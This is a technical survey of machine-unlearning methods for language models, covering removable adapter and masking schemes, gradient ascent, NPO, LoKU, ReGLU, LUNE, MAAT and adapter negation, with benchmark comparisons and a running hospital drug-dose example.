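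Knowledge can also pass to a successor without the original data. The Heirloom system trains a new adapter on the old model's answers, so the new model may still reproduce most of the doses after the old adapter and the handbook are deleted. Although the successor never trained on the handbook, it would have turned out differently without it, so it fails the comparison with a retrained model.

The hospital has the least control over published copies. If it released the adapter, deleting its own file doesn't affect the copies other people downloaded. They may also have merged the adapter into their own models, where it no longer exists as a separate part. The hospital can ask known recipients to delete their copies, but it can't verify from its own files that they did.

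### Removable weights built in during pretraining

Developers who train their own base model can try to confine chosen knowledge to weights they can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. The whole network still processes the text, but a mask blocks or weakens updates outside a chosen region. Deleting that region after training should remove the knowledge.

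In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed the updates for 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of its first eight layers. Deleting this part raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on biology papers, but by 1.94 on general web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two biology examples. The loss on biology remained 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for general text. The removal was therefore selective only after the repair, and its lasting effect was modest.

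Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the subject that may have to go, and treats texts according to their labels:

- A text labelled as biology passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- A text labelled as something else passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
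- An unlabelled text trains all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. To measure how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then zeroed the weights reserved for Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. Afterward, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and it was higher in smaller models.

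They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance on the subject. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount. A model treated with RMU, an approximate unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal vectors for the forget set, needed only 13 million tokens.

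The method slowed learning on general subjects, with a loss equivalent to about 5% less training compute. The model also learned biology badly, and before removal it predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. This is the more serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the knowledge before removing it. Looser masking improved biology learning, and removal still worked well.

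GRAM, a looser approach from Roland and colleagues, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. A labelled virology text always updates the virology module, and in their main experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time. The table compares GRAM with other methods on children's stories sorted by topic. All scores are compute ratios, and the last column gives scores on the removed topics after brief retraining on 128 stories from each.

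| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a frozen base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (approximate unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict those stories from stories on other topics. The LoRA adapters appear to remove the most knowledge, but part of the difference probably comes from their base model, which had less training and also scored lowest on general stories. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to guess at random on the forget set, removed the least, and retraining reversed nearly all of that removal.

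GRAM's clearest advantage over LoRA appeared when half the labels were missing. Its ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering, while its score on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation they call absorption. Once a module has specialised in virology, it also helps predict unlabelled virology papers, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this in their Spanish experiment, where unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others.

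None of these methods gives the exact guarantee of a separate adapter. In GRAM, the shared weights train directly on some of the data that may later need to be removed. In selective gradient masking, the shared weights train on unlabelled text while the reserved weights are active, so their updates can contain traces like the −0.3 in the drug example. A developer who has complete labels and adds the subject after pretraining gets a stronger guarantee from an ordinary adapter.

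Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, try to make individual documents removable. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that every article uses and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator selects 100 neurons from the pool based on the article's title. To remove an article, the software switches from that article's 100 neurons to those of the most similar article.

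Most facts found only in the removed article disappeared, while facts also found in other articles remained. Some facts unique to the removed article survived too, but a model retrained without it could also infer them. This is the right result for the publisher in the licensing dispute, because its claim covers the handbook and not every dose in it.

Switching off an article this way leaves its weights in place, so anyone who has the model and knows the title can switch it back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that the developer can instead permanently set the article's neurons to zero. But six million articles share the pool, and about 75,000 of them use each neuron. Each permanent deletion removes about one in eighty of the neurons that other articles still have, so after 55 deletions an average article would have lost half its neurons.

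## How can part of an adapter's knowledge be removed or overwritten?

A hospital that has to remove one drug handbook from an adapter trained on fifty can retrain on the other forty-nine only if it still has their text. If it doesn't, or if another organisation supplied the finished adapter, it has to edit the adapter's weights. *U-CAN* (2026) formally defines the task as changing an adapter trained on both a forget set and a retain set so that it loses only the knowledge from the forget set, while the base model stays frozen.

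This is hard because the facts share weights. Take the single-matrix example again, with scores for "5 mg" and "10 mg". Suppose the adapter returns (1, 0) both for drug A, which has to go, and for drug C, which has to stay, and that their keys overlap by 0.3. An edit along drug A's key lowers the 5 mg score by c and raises the 10 mg score by c. The scores become

drug A: (1 − c, c)

drug C: (1 − 0.3c, 0.3c)

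Drug A's answer changes once c exceeds 0.5, and drug C's once c exceeds 1.67, so c must be between those values. A better edit uses only the part of drug A's key that is orthogonal to drug C's key, which leaves drug C's scores unchanged. But a rank-16 adapter reduces every key to sixteen numbers. Once the reduced keys of the retained facts span all sixteen dimensions, changing only B always alters the output for at least one of those facts.

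In the example, exact removal would leave an adapter trained only on drug C, which would return 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0) for drug A. That adapter would still lean towards 5 mg, because drug C is similar and has that dose. An edit that switches drug A's answer to 10 mg therefore goes further than retraining without drug A would.

### Pushing the old answer down

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Instead of raising the probability of the answers in the forget set, it lowers them by minimising

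log p(answer | question)

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradient ascent often ruins a model. If the correct token has probability p, each step pushes its score down in proportion to 1 − p. As the model forgets the fact and p falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the push grows from 0.01 to 0.99. The objective has no lower limit, so training has no natural stopping point. Each step also raises the scores of all other tokens, including ones that make no sense in the sentence.

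The usual remedy adds a penalty for damage to the retain set:

log p(forget answers) + γ · (loss on the retain set)

A variant penalises the KL divergence from the model's original answers on the retain set. Both versions preserve only the knowledge that the retain examples cover, and the first term still has no lower bound.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) puts a brake on the ascent. It starts from a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and drops the preferred answer. Let ρ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

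(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

and its gradient is the gradient of ordinary ascent multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which weakens the push against it. With β = 0.9, the value used in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the factor is 0.22 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value and 0.004 when it is a thousandth. As β approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

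The brake doesn't determine what the model will answer instead. Cha and colleagues' inverted hinge loss does, at least for the next token. For each token of the forget text, it minimises

1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

which always lies between 0 and 2. Training moves probability from the correct token to the runner-up and then levels off, so the text tends to stay fluent. After "the usual dose is", however, the runner-up is probably another dose. *BLADE* (2026) aims for uncertainty instead. It spreads the probability over many tokens on the forget set, while keeping the loss on the retain set below a chosen limit. In the drug example, that would mean equal scores for 5 mg and 10 mg.

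### Choosing which weights to change

All these objectives can train a new LoRA adapter on top of the model that holds the unwanted facts. Cha and colleagues found that an ordinary adapter works badly for this. They removed sets of 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, that GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, had memorised in pretraining. Training stopped once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on general text, where lower is better.

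| Method | Weights trained | 125M model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 577.8 | 17.9 |
| Ascent with retain loss | All | 54.2 | 17.9 |
| Ascent with retain loss | LoRA, rank 16 | 129.4 | 61.1 |
| Inverted hinge with retain loss | All | 18.1 | 10.7 |
| Inverted hinge with retain loss | LoRA, rank 16 | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| LoKU | LoRA, rank 16 | 24.0 | 16.0 |

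LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but here it did more damage. Cha and colleagues suggest that the low rank makes precise removal difficult, so training has to run longer or be more aggressive. Adapters on the feed-forward layers succeeded more often than adapters on the attention layers alone, which fits earlier results on where adapters store facts.

LoKU, their full method, combines the inverted hinge loss with a better starting point. For every weight, they estimate its importance to the forget set and to the retain set from squared gradients, and divide the first estimate by the second. A weight with importances of 1 and 0.1 has a ratio of 10, while one with importances of 4 and 8 has a ratio of only 0.5, although it matters more to the forget set. They then look for the product BA that best approximates W where the ratios are high:

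minimise Σᵢⱼ (ratioᵢⱼ · (W − BA)ᵢⱼ)²

In practice, every row gets a single ratio so that one singular value decomposition solves the problem. The adapter starts as this BA, and the frozen weights become W − BA. The model's answers are unchanged at first, but the trainable part now contains the weights most specific to the forget set. Deleting the new adapter no longer restores the old model, because BA has been subtracted from the frozen weights.

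LoKU did less damage than ordinary LoRA, but training all the weights with the same loss did even better. These results may not apply to a hospital's case, where the unwanted facts came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, doubt that importance ratios can separate the facts at all, because a single weight takes part in many of them. Their method, ReGLU, compares the layer's output vectors for forget and retain examples. It summarises each group in a matrix that records how strongly the outputs extend in every direction, and computes

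C = (1 − β) C_forget − β C_retain

The adapter starts along the r directions in which C is largest. Suppose forget outputs have strengths of 4 in one direction and 3 in another, while retain outputs have strengths of 3.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.3, the value that worked best, the first direction scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3.8 = 1.66 and the second scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.95. ReGLU ranks the second direction higher, even though forget outputs are weaker there, because retain outputs have little strength there.

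During training, a penalty ‖BᵀP‖² pushes the adapter's output toward being at right angles to P, the main directions of the outputs on retained facts. This limits the direction of the adapter's changes to those outputs, but doesn't reduce the changes to zero.

Xiao and colleagues tested ReGLU on TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors that *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning. TOFU's two main scores are model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines several measures of performance on the remaining invented authors (the retain set), real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's scores on the forget questions with those of a model trained only on the retain set. It is close to 1 when the test finds no difference between the models. Maini and colleagues,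 who built TOFU, found that none of their baseline methods unlearned effectively.

The table shows the logarithm of the p-value for Llama-2-7B, so 0 is the best possible result. Every method kept at least 95% of the original model's utility.

| Method | Forget 1% of authors | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −2.9 | −14.0 | −16.9 |
| Ascent with retain loss | −3.3 | −13.2 | −13.8 |
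| Inverted hinge with retain loss | −2.9 | −14.3 | −16.6 |
| LoKU | −2.2 | −11.2 | −7.5 |
| ReGLU with inverted hinge | −0.7 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

ReGLU came closest to retraining at every forget-set size. At 5%, however, its model was still clearly distinguishable from the retrained one, since a log p-value of −5.4 means a p-value below 0.005 whether the logarithm is natural or base 10. The good result at 1% is weak evidence because that forget set has only 40 questions, and a test on so few answers can miss large differences.

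Xiao and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each method its best forget quality. Measuring forget quality requires a retrained model, and a hospital that can train that model doesn't need the unlearned one. Retraining is probably also much faster than LoKU, which took 23 GPU hours to prepare its starting point for the 10% forget set, while a new adapter would be trained on only the other 3,600 short questions. ReGLU's starting point took about half an hour to prepare.

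It is also hard to know when to stop training without a retrained model for comparison. Cha and colleagues saw forget quality peak and then fall as training continued, because the model had become less likely to give the forgotten answers than a model that had never seen them.

### Writing a new answer over the old one

LUNE, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, avoids gradient ascent and trains a new adapter on substitute answers. For the capital of France, the substitute could be "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". A language model writes the substitutes, and a filter discards hedged answers and any that repeat the original fact. Training minimises

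−log p(substitute answer | question)

Liu and colleagues describe this as reducing the probability of undesired responses, but the formula does so only indirectly, by raising the probability of the substitute responses. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on false statements.

On the TOFU benchmark, LUNE removed the old answer from the open model Mistral-7B for 89% of the prompts and 81% of the reworded ones, compared with 70% and 63% for gradient ascent and 85% and 76% for negative preference optimization. The LUNE model kept 94% of its general performance. Because that figure is an average, the model could still have lost many individual facts, as other models taught false replacements did.

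Much of LUNE's success may be ordinary forgetting. In another experiment, on a set of real-world facts, training on explicit false answers removed the old answer for 88.5% of prompts. Training on hedged statements such as "Paris may not always be considered France's capital" did so for 78.0%. Loosely related statements such as "France has many important cities" did so for 65.3%, even though they didn't contradict the old answers.

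The privacy results are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that an attacker trying to identify training items was right 18.0% of the time on TOFU, and they treat lower figures as better. If half the items had been in the training data, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and this attacker could reach 82% by reversing every answer.

The choice of substitute also matters. A model trained to answer "The CEO of Google is not Sundar Pichai" still connects the two names, and "This patient does not have diabetes" could reveal what the patient wanted removed. Substituting a false dose hides the old one but could harm someone. Overwriting suits a hospital best when the substitute is true, as when a new protocol replaces an old one. Overwriting is then the same task as adding a fact and benefits from the same varied training examples.

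### Adding and subtracting adapters

If an adapter adds knowledge, subtracting one might remove it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, worked out how to do this without further training. Reversing the sign of every number in a LoRA adapter has no effect, because

(−B)(−A) = BA

Negating only B reverses a LoRA update, because (−B)A = −BA. For (IA)³, which multiplies activations by a trained vector l, the opposite of l is 2 − l, because a value of 1 leaves an activation unchanged.

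How much to subtract matters as much as the sign. Subtracting s times the adapter from the adapted model gives

W + BA − sBA = W + (1 − s)BA

Subtracting BA once (s = 1) gives the base model, and subtracting it twice (s = 2) gives W − BA, a model pushed away from what the adapter learned. Zhang and colleagues used W − BA in their main unlearning experiment. They trained an adapter on toxic comments and added its negative to GPT-2, an older language model. With the original adapter, 34.3% of the generated texts were toxic, compared with 5.8% for the base model and 0.1% for the model with the negated adapter, whose perplexity barely increased. The negated adapter thus reduced a tendency that GPT-2 already had from pretraining.

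That is useful for reducing toxicity, but not for deleting a fact without leaving a trace. If the base model scores both doses at zero and the adapter returns (1, 0) for drug A, subtracting the adapter once from the fine-tuned model gives (0, 0), and subtracting it twice gives (−1, 0). The model is then less likely than the base model to answer 5 mg, so anyone who compares the two can identify the deleted dose.

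An owner could train a small adapter on the unwanted handbook alone, then subtract it from the large adapter to remove that part. But the small adapter also learns things the model should keep, such as how to write a sentence about a drug. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted an adapter trained on untruthful answers from one trained on good answers. Truthfulness improved slightly when the subtracted adapter was given a weight of 0.2, but above 0.6 the text became repetitive. Subtraction also removed the grammar and reasoning that fluent false answers need.

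Their solution subtracts only the part of the bad adapter that the good one doesn't share. For each row of the update matrix, let v⁺ be the good adapter's row and v⁻ the bad one's. The shared direction lies halfway between them. If v⁺ = (1, 0) and v⁻ = (0.6, 0.8), the part of v⁻ along the shared direction is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4). Subtracting the remainder from v⁺ gives (1.2, −0.4), while subtracting all of v⁻ gives (0.4, −0.8). On one multiple-choice truthfulness test, the score rose from 33.3% to 36.0% with this method and to 33.5% with plain subtraction. With this method, the text also stayed fluent at higher subtraction weights.

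Untruthfulness and toxicity are general tendencies, so these experiments provide little evidence about removing particular facts. An adapter trained separately on one handbook also doesn't match what the large adapter learned from that handbook, because training on fifty handbooks together produces different weights. Subtracting the separate adapter can leave traces like the −0.3 in the earlier example.

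### Editing the terms of one adapter

Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *MAAT*, edit the original adapter directly. They first taught facts to Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B, two small open models, through rank-32 adapters, which they kept separate from the base model. Their method then removes half of these facts in several phases:

1. **Projected ascent.** The method computes the gradient g_f of the loss on a forget fact and the gradient g_r of the damage to the retain set. If moving along g_f would increase that damage, it removes the harmful component: g_f − (g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r. With g_f = (1, 1) and g_r = (1, 0), for example, it moves along (0, 1).
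2. **Pruning.** Each of the adapter's 32 terms gets a score for how strongly forget facts affect its column of B. In the feed-forward layers, the method sets the highest-scoring terms to zero, 15% of them on Llama and 2% on Gemma.
3. **Partial negation.** The method selects the half of the terms with the highest forget scores and subtracts α times their columns from B.
4. **Repair.** For 300 steps, the adapter trains to match its old outputs and internal vectors on the retain set. Two further terms in the loss keep its predictions on the forget set uncertain and discourage the removed columns from returning.

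The settings make this procedure simpler than its description. On Llama, α is 1, so partial negation sets each selected column to zero. In effect, the method deletes half of the adapter's terms and retrains the rest on the facts to keep. On Gemma, α is 0.05, so the selected columns shrink by only 5%, and the share selected is 2% of 32 terms, which is less than one term.

Deleting terms also relies on each term having a separate role. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the adapters BA and (BR)(R⁻¹A) give identical outputs but divide them into different terms. Training produces one such division, but nothing in the LoRA formula makes it separate the facts to forget from the facts to retain.

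Yagnik and colleagues compiled a test called 5WBENCH because 85% of the TOFU questions they classified ask "what" and only 1.2% ask "why". 5WBENCH has 5,000 questions, with 1,000 each for who, what, when, where and why, split equally between forget and retain sets. Answers to the "why" questions average 40 tokens, compared with 4 to 11 for the other types, and 44% of them involve several steps of reasoning. 5WBENCH draws on a collection of real-world claims, so the base models may already have known some of the answers.

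The evaluation used 500 forget and 500 retain questions. Another language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, judged whether each response contained the correct answer. If it didn't, the fact counted as forgotten. The last column is the share of forget facts lost minus the share of retain facts lost, so a method that lost equal shares of both would score zero.

| Method on Llama 3.2-3B | Forgotten | Retained | Difference in loss |
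|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 53.2% | 10.6 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 33.8% | 69.8% | 3.6 |
| Full negation of the adapter | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 77.4% | 35.2% | 12.6 |
| MAAT | 77.4% | 71.6% | 49.0 |

MAAT was by far the most selective method here. Removing the entire adapter would remove both kinds of fact even if they were in completely separate terms, so the result for full negation doesn't prove that the adapter's weights encode them together, as Yagnik and colleagues conclude. It is also unclear what the full negation baseline did. At the stated α of 1, it should set B to zero and restore the base model, which writes fluent English, but the sample outputs are gibberish. This would fit an edit that went past the base model, though the paper doesn't explain it.

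A smaller ablation on 200 questions gives better evidence that the facts are entangled. Without partial negation, forgetting was 43% and retention was 90%. When Yagnik and colleagues also pruned 1% of the terms in the attention layers, presumably one term per matrix, forgetting rose to 70% but retention fell to 54%. One term apparently held much of both the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be retained. With partial negation instead of attention pruning, forgetting was 71% and retention was 76%.

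Training on the retain set alone made the model lose 77.4% of the facts in the forget set, exactly as many as with MAAT. A high forgetting score by itself is therefore no evidence of targeted removal, since any further training can make an adapter lose facts that aren't in the training data. The model also failed 65% of the questions about the retain-set facts it was trained on, which suggests that the training settings were poor or that the model had started declining to answer. In one sample, it responded that it had no specific information.

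MAAT's lead was much smaller in other tests. On Gemma, the difference in loss was 25.8 points for MAAT and 21.8 for training on the retain set. On TOFU with Llama, the differences were 14.1 and 12.1 points. In that test, MAAT removed 67.5% of the knowledge to be forgotten but preserved only 46.6% of the knowledge to be kept, which would be unacceptable for a hospital's protocols.

The comparison also omits the most important alternative, which is training a new adapter on the retain set. MAAT needs the retain set for two of its phases, and anyone who has the whole set can retrain. On Llama, projected ascent alone took 6,000 steps, 12 for each of the 500 forget facts. Ten passes over 500 retained facts would process 5,000 examples, so retraining might have been no slower, and it would have removed the forget set exactly. A method like MAAT would be more useful if it also worked with a small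 sample of the retain set, which Yagnik and colleagues did not test.

### Wrong answers also count as forgotten

The 5WBENCH judge checks only whether the true answer is present. A refusal, a false answer and gibberish all count as successful forgetting, which is how full negation scored 99.8%. LUNE's success rate has the same weakness, because any output without the old answer counts as a success.

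One question was why a radio station had carried a certain music format in the 1990s. The true answer was a popular countdown show. After MAAT, the model replied that the station had played a mix of classic and current hits. Yagnik and colleagues present this as a success because the reply is fluent and doesn't reveal the true answer. But the reason is invented, and a hospital would much rather have a model decline to answer than invent a reason for giving a drug.

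The score also includes facts the adapter never learned properly. Before unlearning, the Llama adapter's answers overlapped with the reference answers by 0.98 on the retain set but only 0.81 on the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the "forgotten" answers were probably wrong from the start. As with negative flips, the score should include only questions the model answered correctly before unlearning.

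Very low overlap with the reference answers can be a sign that unlearning has failed. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared the wording of answers about TOFU's forgotten authors with the reference answers, and found that most existing methods scored far below a retrained model because their answers were mostly nonsense. The retrained model still has some overlap because it writes a plausible biography in the right form. TOFU's forget quality metric can penalise nonsense answers, since it measures similarity to the retrained model, not just whether the fact is absent.

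### Overwriting, suppressing and removing

The right method and the right test depend on why the hospital wants the old answer gone. In the drug example, the aims lead to different results for drug A:

| Aim | What the model should do | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the fact | Give the new dose | The protocol has changed |
| Suppress the answer | Decline to give a dose | The old dose is unsafe and no replacement exists yet |
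| Remove the data's influence | Answer like an adapter trained without the data, even if it leans towards 5 mg | A licence or a patient's consent has ended |

An overwritten fact needs the same tests as any newly added one. If a dose is updated, for example, the old dose may remain in the weights, but that matters little as long as the model reliably gives the new one. Suppressed facts also need tests with reworded and indirect questions, and tests of whether later changes to the model bring the answer back.

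Removing influence is harder to verify because success can't be checked against a list of correct or incorrect answers. Two models can give the same dose, one by inferring it from similar drugs and the other by using what it retained from the handbook. All the methods above, from gradient ascent to MAAT, are approximate, so retraining remains the better choice for a legal deletion request if the retain set still exists.

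LUNE trains a new adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage because the owner can return to the old model. But if the hospital adds such an adapter as a separate file, anyone who can switch it off gets the old answers back, even if the edit was successful. To prevent this, the hospital would have to merge the new adapter into the model, distribute only the merged weights, and delete every copy of the earlier adapter. Most of these methods also require the forget set, so the hospital can't delete the handbook's text until editing and testing are complete.

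## Is added knowledge easier to remove than pretrained knowledge?

Many researchers expect added knowledge to be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, partly because the model trains on less text about it. A celebrity appears in thousands of pretraining texts, while an invented author may appear in only twenty fine-tuning questions. Fine-tuning also comes last, so training in reverse may undo it, and the new facts have few links to the model's other knowledge.

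Such links matter because editing one fact also shifts every fact with an overlapping key, as in the single-matrix example. A fact about an invented drug may overlap with a handful of others, while one about aspirin may overlap with thousands, so removing the aspirin fact does far more damage to other facts.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, state the hypothesis formally. If the unwanted knowledge came from fine-tuning, returning to the base weights removes it at no cost to what the base model knew. If it came from pretraining, the model's score on it has to fall by some amount γ from its level in the base model, and the score on other knowledge then falls by at least

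μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

K limits how fast the unwanted score can change as the weights move, so the weights must move by at least γ/K. μ measures how sharply damage to other knowledge grows with the distance moved, and ε₀ limits how much a small move could improve that knowledge. With γ = 1, K = 2, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.05, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the damage to other knowledge is at least 0.025.

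The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires that moving the weights in any direction harms the other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues concede is a strong condition. As with the earlier bound for spectral clipping, μ may be close to zero in a large network, which would make the bound uninformative. The result that fine-tuned knowledge can be removed without harming other knowledge applies to deleting a whole adapter, not to removing one handbook out of fifty.

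Experiments could count against the hypothesis. Removing added facts might take as long as removing pretrained ones, or do as much damage. The difference might vanish once the model has seen both kinds of fact equally often. Recently learned material might even be slower to remove than older material.

### Invented authors and celebrities

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, made an early comparison on Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on TOFU's invented authors, apparently by training all the weights, since they mention no adapter. They then applied five unlearning methods to 20 of these authors and 20 celebrities, one at a time, using 20 questions and answers about each. The methods were gradient ascent, three variants that also use a retain set, and training the model to decline to answer.

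When Ma and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of one celebrity, its knowledge of other celebrities changed in much the same way as its general knowledge. When they removed knowledge of an invented author, three of the five methods harmed knowledge of the other invented authors more than pretrained knowledge. They report this comparison only as curves, but they give figures for the invented authors in their main experiment, which used the chat version of the model. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the removal of one author.

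| Method | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Negative preference optimization with retain loss | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Training to decline | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned knowledge is more vulnerable, but much of the damage fell on authors the model was supposed to keep, so this doesn't mean the knowledge is easy to remove selectively. The retain set explains part of this, because it consisted of general trivia, which protects pretrained facts but not invented authors. It can't explain all of it, since gradient ascent uses no retain set and shows the same gap. The 0.08 in the last row mostly reflects refusals, as the model still gave the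 tokens of the correct answers an average probability of about 0.72.

### Fictional people and celebrities in pictures

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, studied LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They used LoRA to teach it about 100 fictional people and then removed 50 of them. For the pretrained case, they started with 153 celebrities, picked the 45 that the model knew well, and removed 20 of those. Each person had ten questions, half with a photograph. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and negative preference optimization to remove the knowledge.

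All three methods lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten, both fictional people and celebrities. Removing the fictional people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10% of its original value, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

The cause of this large difference is uncertain. Kawakami and colleagues state that they used LoRA to remove the fictional people, but do not say whether they used it for the celebrities. If they trained all the weights for the celebrities, that may explain some of the extra damage. Their results show that the choice of weights matters. In another test, apparently on the fictional people, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it changed both the language model and the component that passes image information to it, and to 48.8 when it changed only the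 language model.

Even the fictional people were hard to remove selectively. In the milder version of that test, accuracy on questions with photographs fell from 78.0% to 9.6% for the people the model was meant to forget, and from 70.0% to 14.8% for those it was meant to remember. When Kawakami and colleagues removed the 50 fictional people in five batches of ten instead of all at once, the model lost nearly all its general ability. A hospital that receives deletion requests one by one can't assume that removal will stay easy just because an adapter added the knowledge.

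### Real and invented faces and landmarks

GEMMU, a benchmark by Chew and colleagues, is a better match. It pairs real faces with fictional people and real landmarks with fictional ones, such as "Scarlet Whispers Abbey". Each fictional set has 40 members. Chew and colleagues added these sets to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with rank-16 LoRA adapters. They also used LoRA for all training-based unlearning, of both real and fictional targets.

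Under negative preference optimization with identical settings, the models' performance on the invented people and landmarks added to them collapsed within the first of eight epochs, while performance on real ones declined much more slowly. The average over eight unlearning methods showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, though some of those methods barely removed anything and others badly damaged the model. Chew and colleagues chose the settings using only real subjects, so tuning is unlikely to have favoured the invented ones. They give the comparison as curves, without exact figures.

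These curves measure how fast knowledge disappears, but not what else is lost with it. This matters especially for negative preference optimization, which was hardly selective on real subjects. On multiple-choice questions with pictures, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 88.8% to 68.6% on subjects to be forgotten and from 86.7% to 65.4% on subjects to be kept. Ascent with retain loss, the best-ranked method on LLaVA, was far more selective, but it still lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 48.5% on subjects to be kept, compared with a drop from 74.9% to 4.3% on subjects to be forgotten.

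Pretrained facts are not always this stubborn if the aim is only to suppress an answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, retrain part of one layer so that questions about the forget set produce internal vectors like those of questions the model declines. They shift each vector a to

a + (average vector of declined questions − average vector of forget questions)

and train the layer to leave the vectors of retained questions alone. On single well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, the overlap with the correct answer fell to zero in three models with about seven billion parameters each. The overlap on retained questions stayed between 0.86 and 0.99. By the measure Shen and colleagues use, which combines both kinds of error, two of the three models did better on these pretrained facts than on invented facts added by fine-tuning. The tests were not matched, and a model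 that declines may still hold the fact, but the result shows that the difficulty depends on the aim as well as on the source of the knowledge.

### What else differs between the two kinds of knowledge

Celebrities and invented authors differ in more than when the model learned about them. The model has usually seen the celebrity far more often and learned more related facts, and its confidence in the answers may have been higher to begin with.

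Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, show that the number of exposures alone can produce a similar pattern. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating one group ten times as often. Before unlearning, the models correctly answered about 80% of the questions about each group. In the smallest model, unlearning pushed question-answering accuracy below 20% for both groups, but the model remained about 20 points better at completing the frequent biographies. In the open model OLMo-7B, unlearning also removed rare real facts faster than facts that occurred at least a hundred times as often in the training data. Both experiments compared only pretrained facts, but their results mean that matching the starting accuracy of added and pretrained facts is not enough for a fair comparison.

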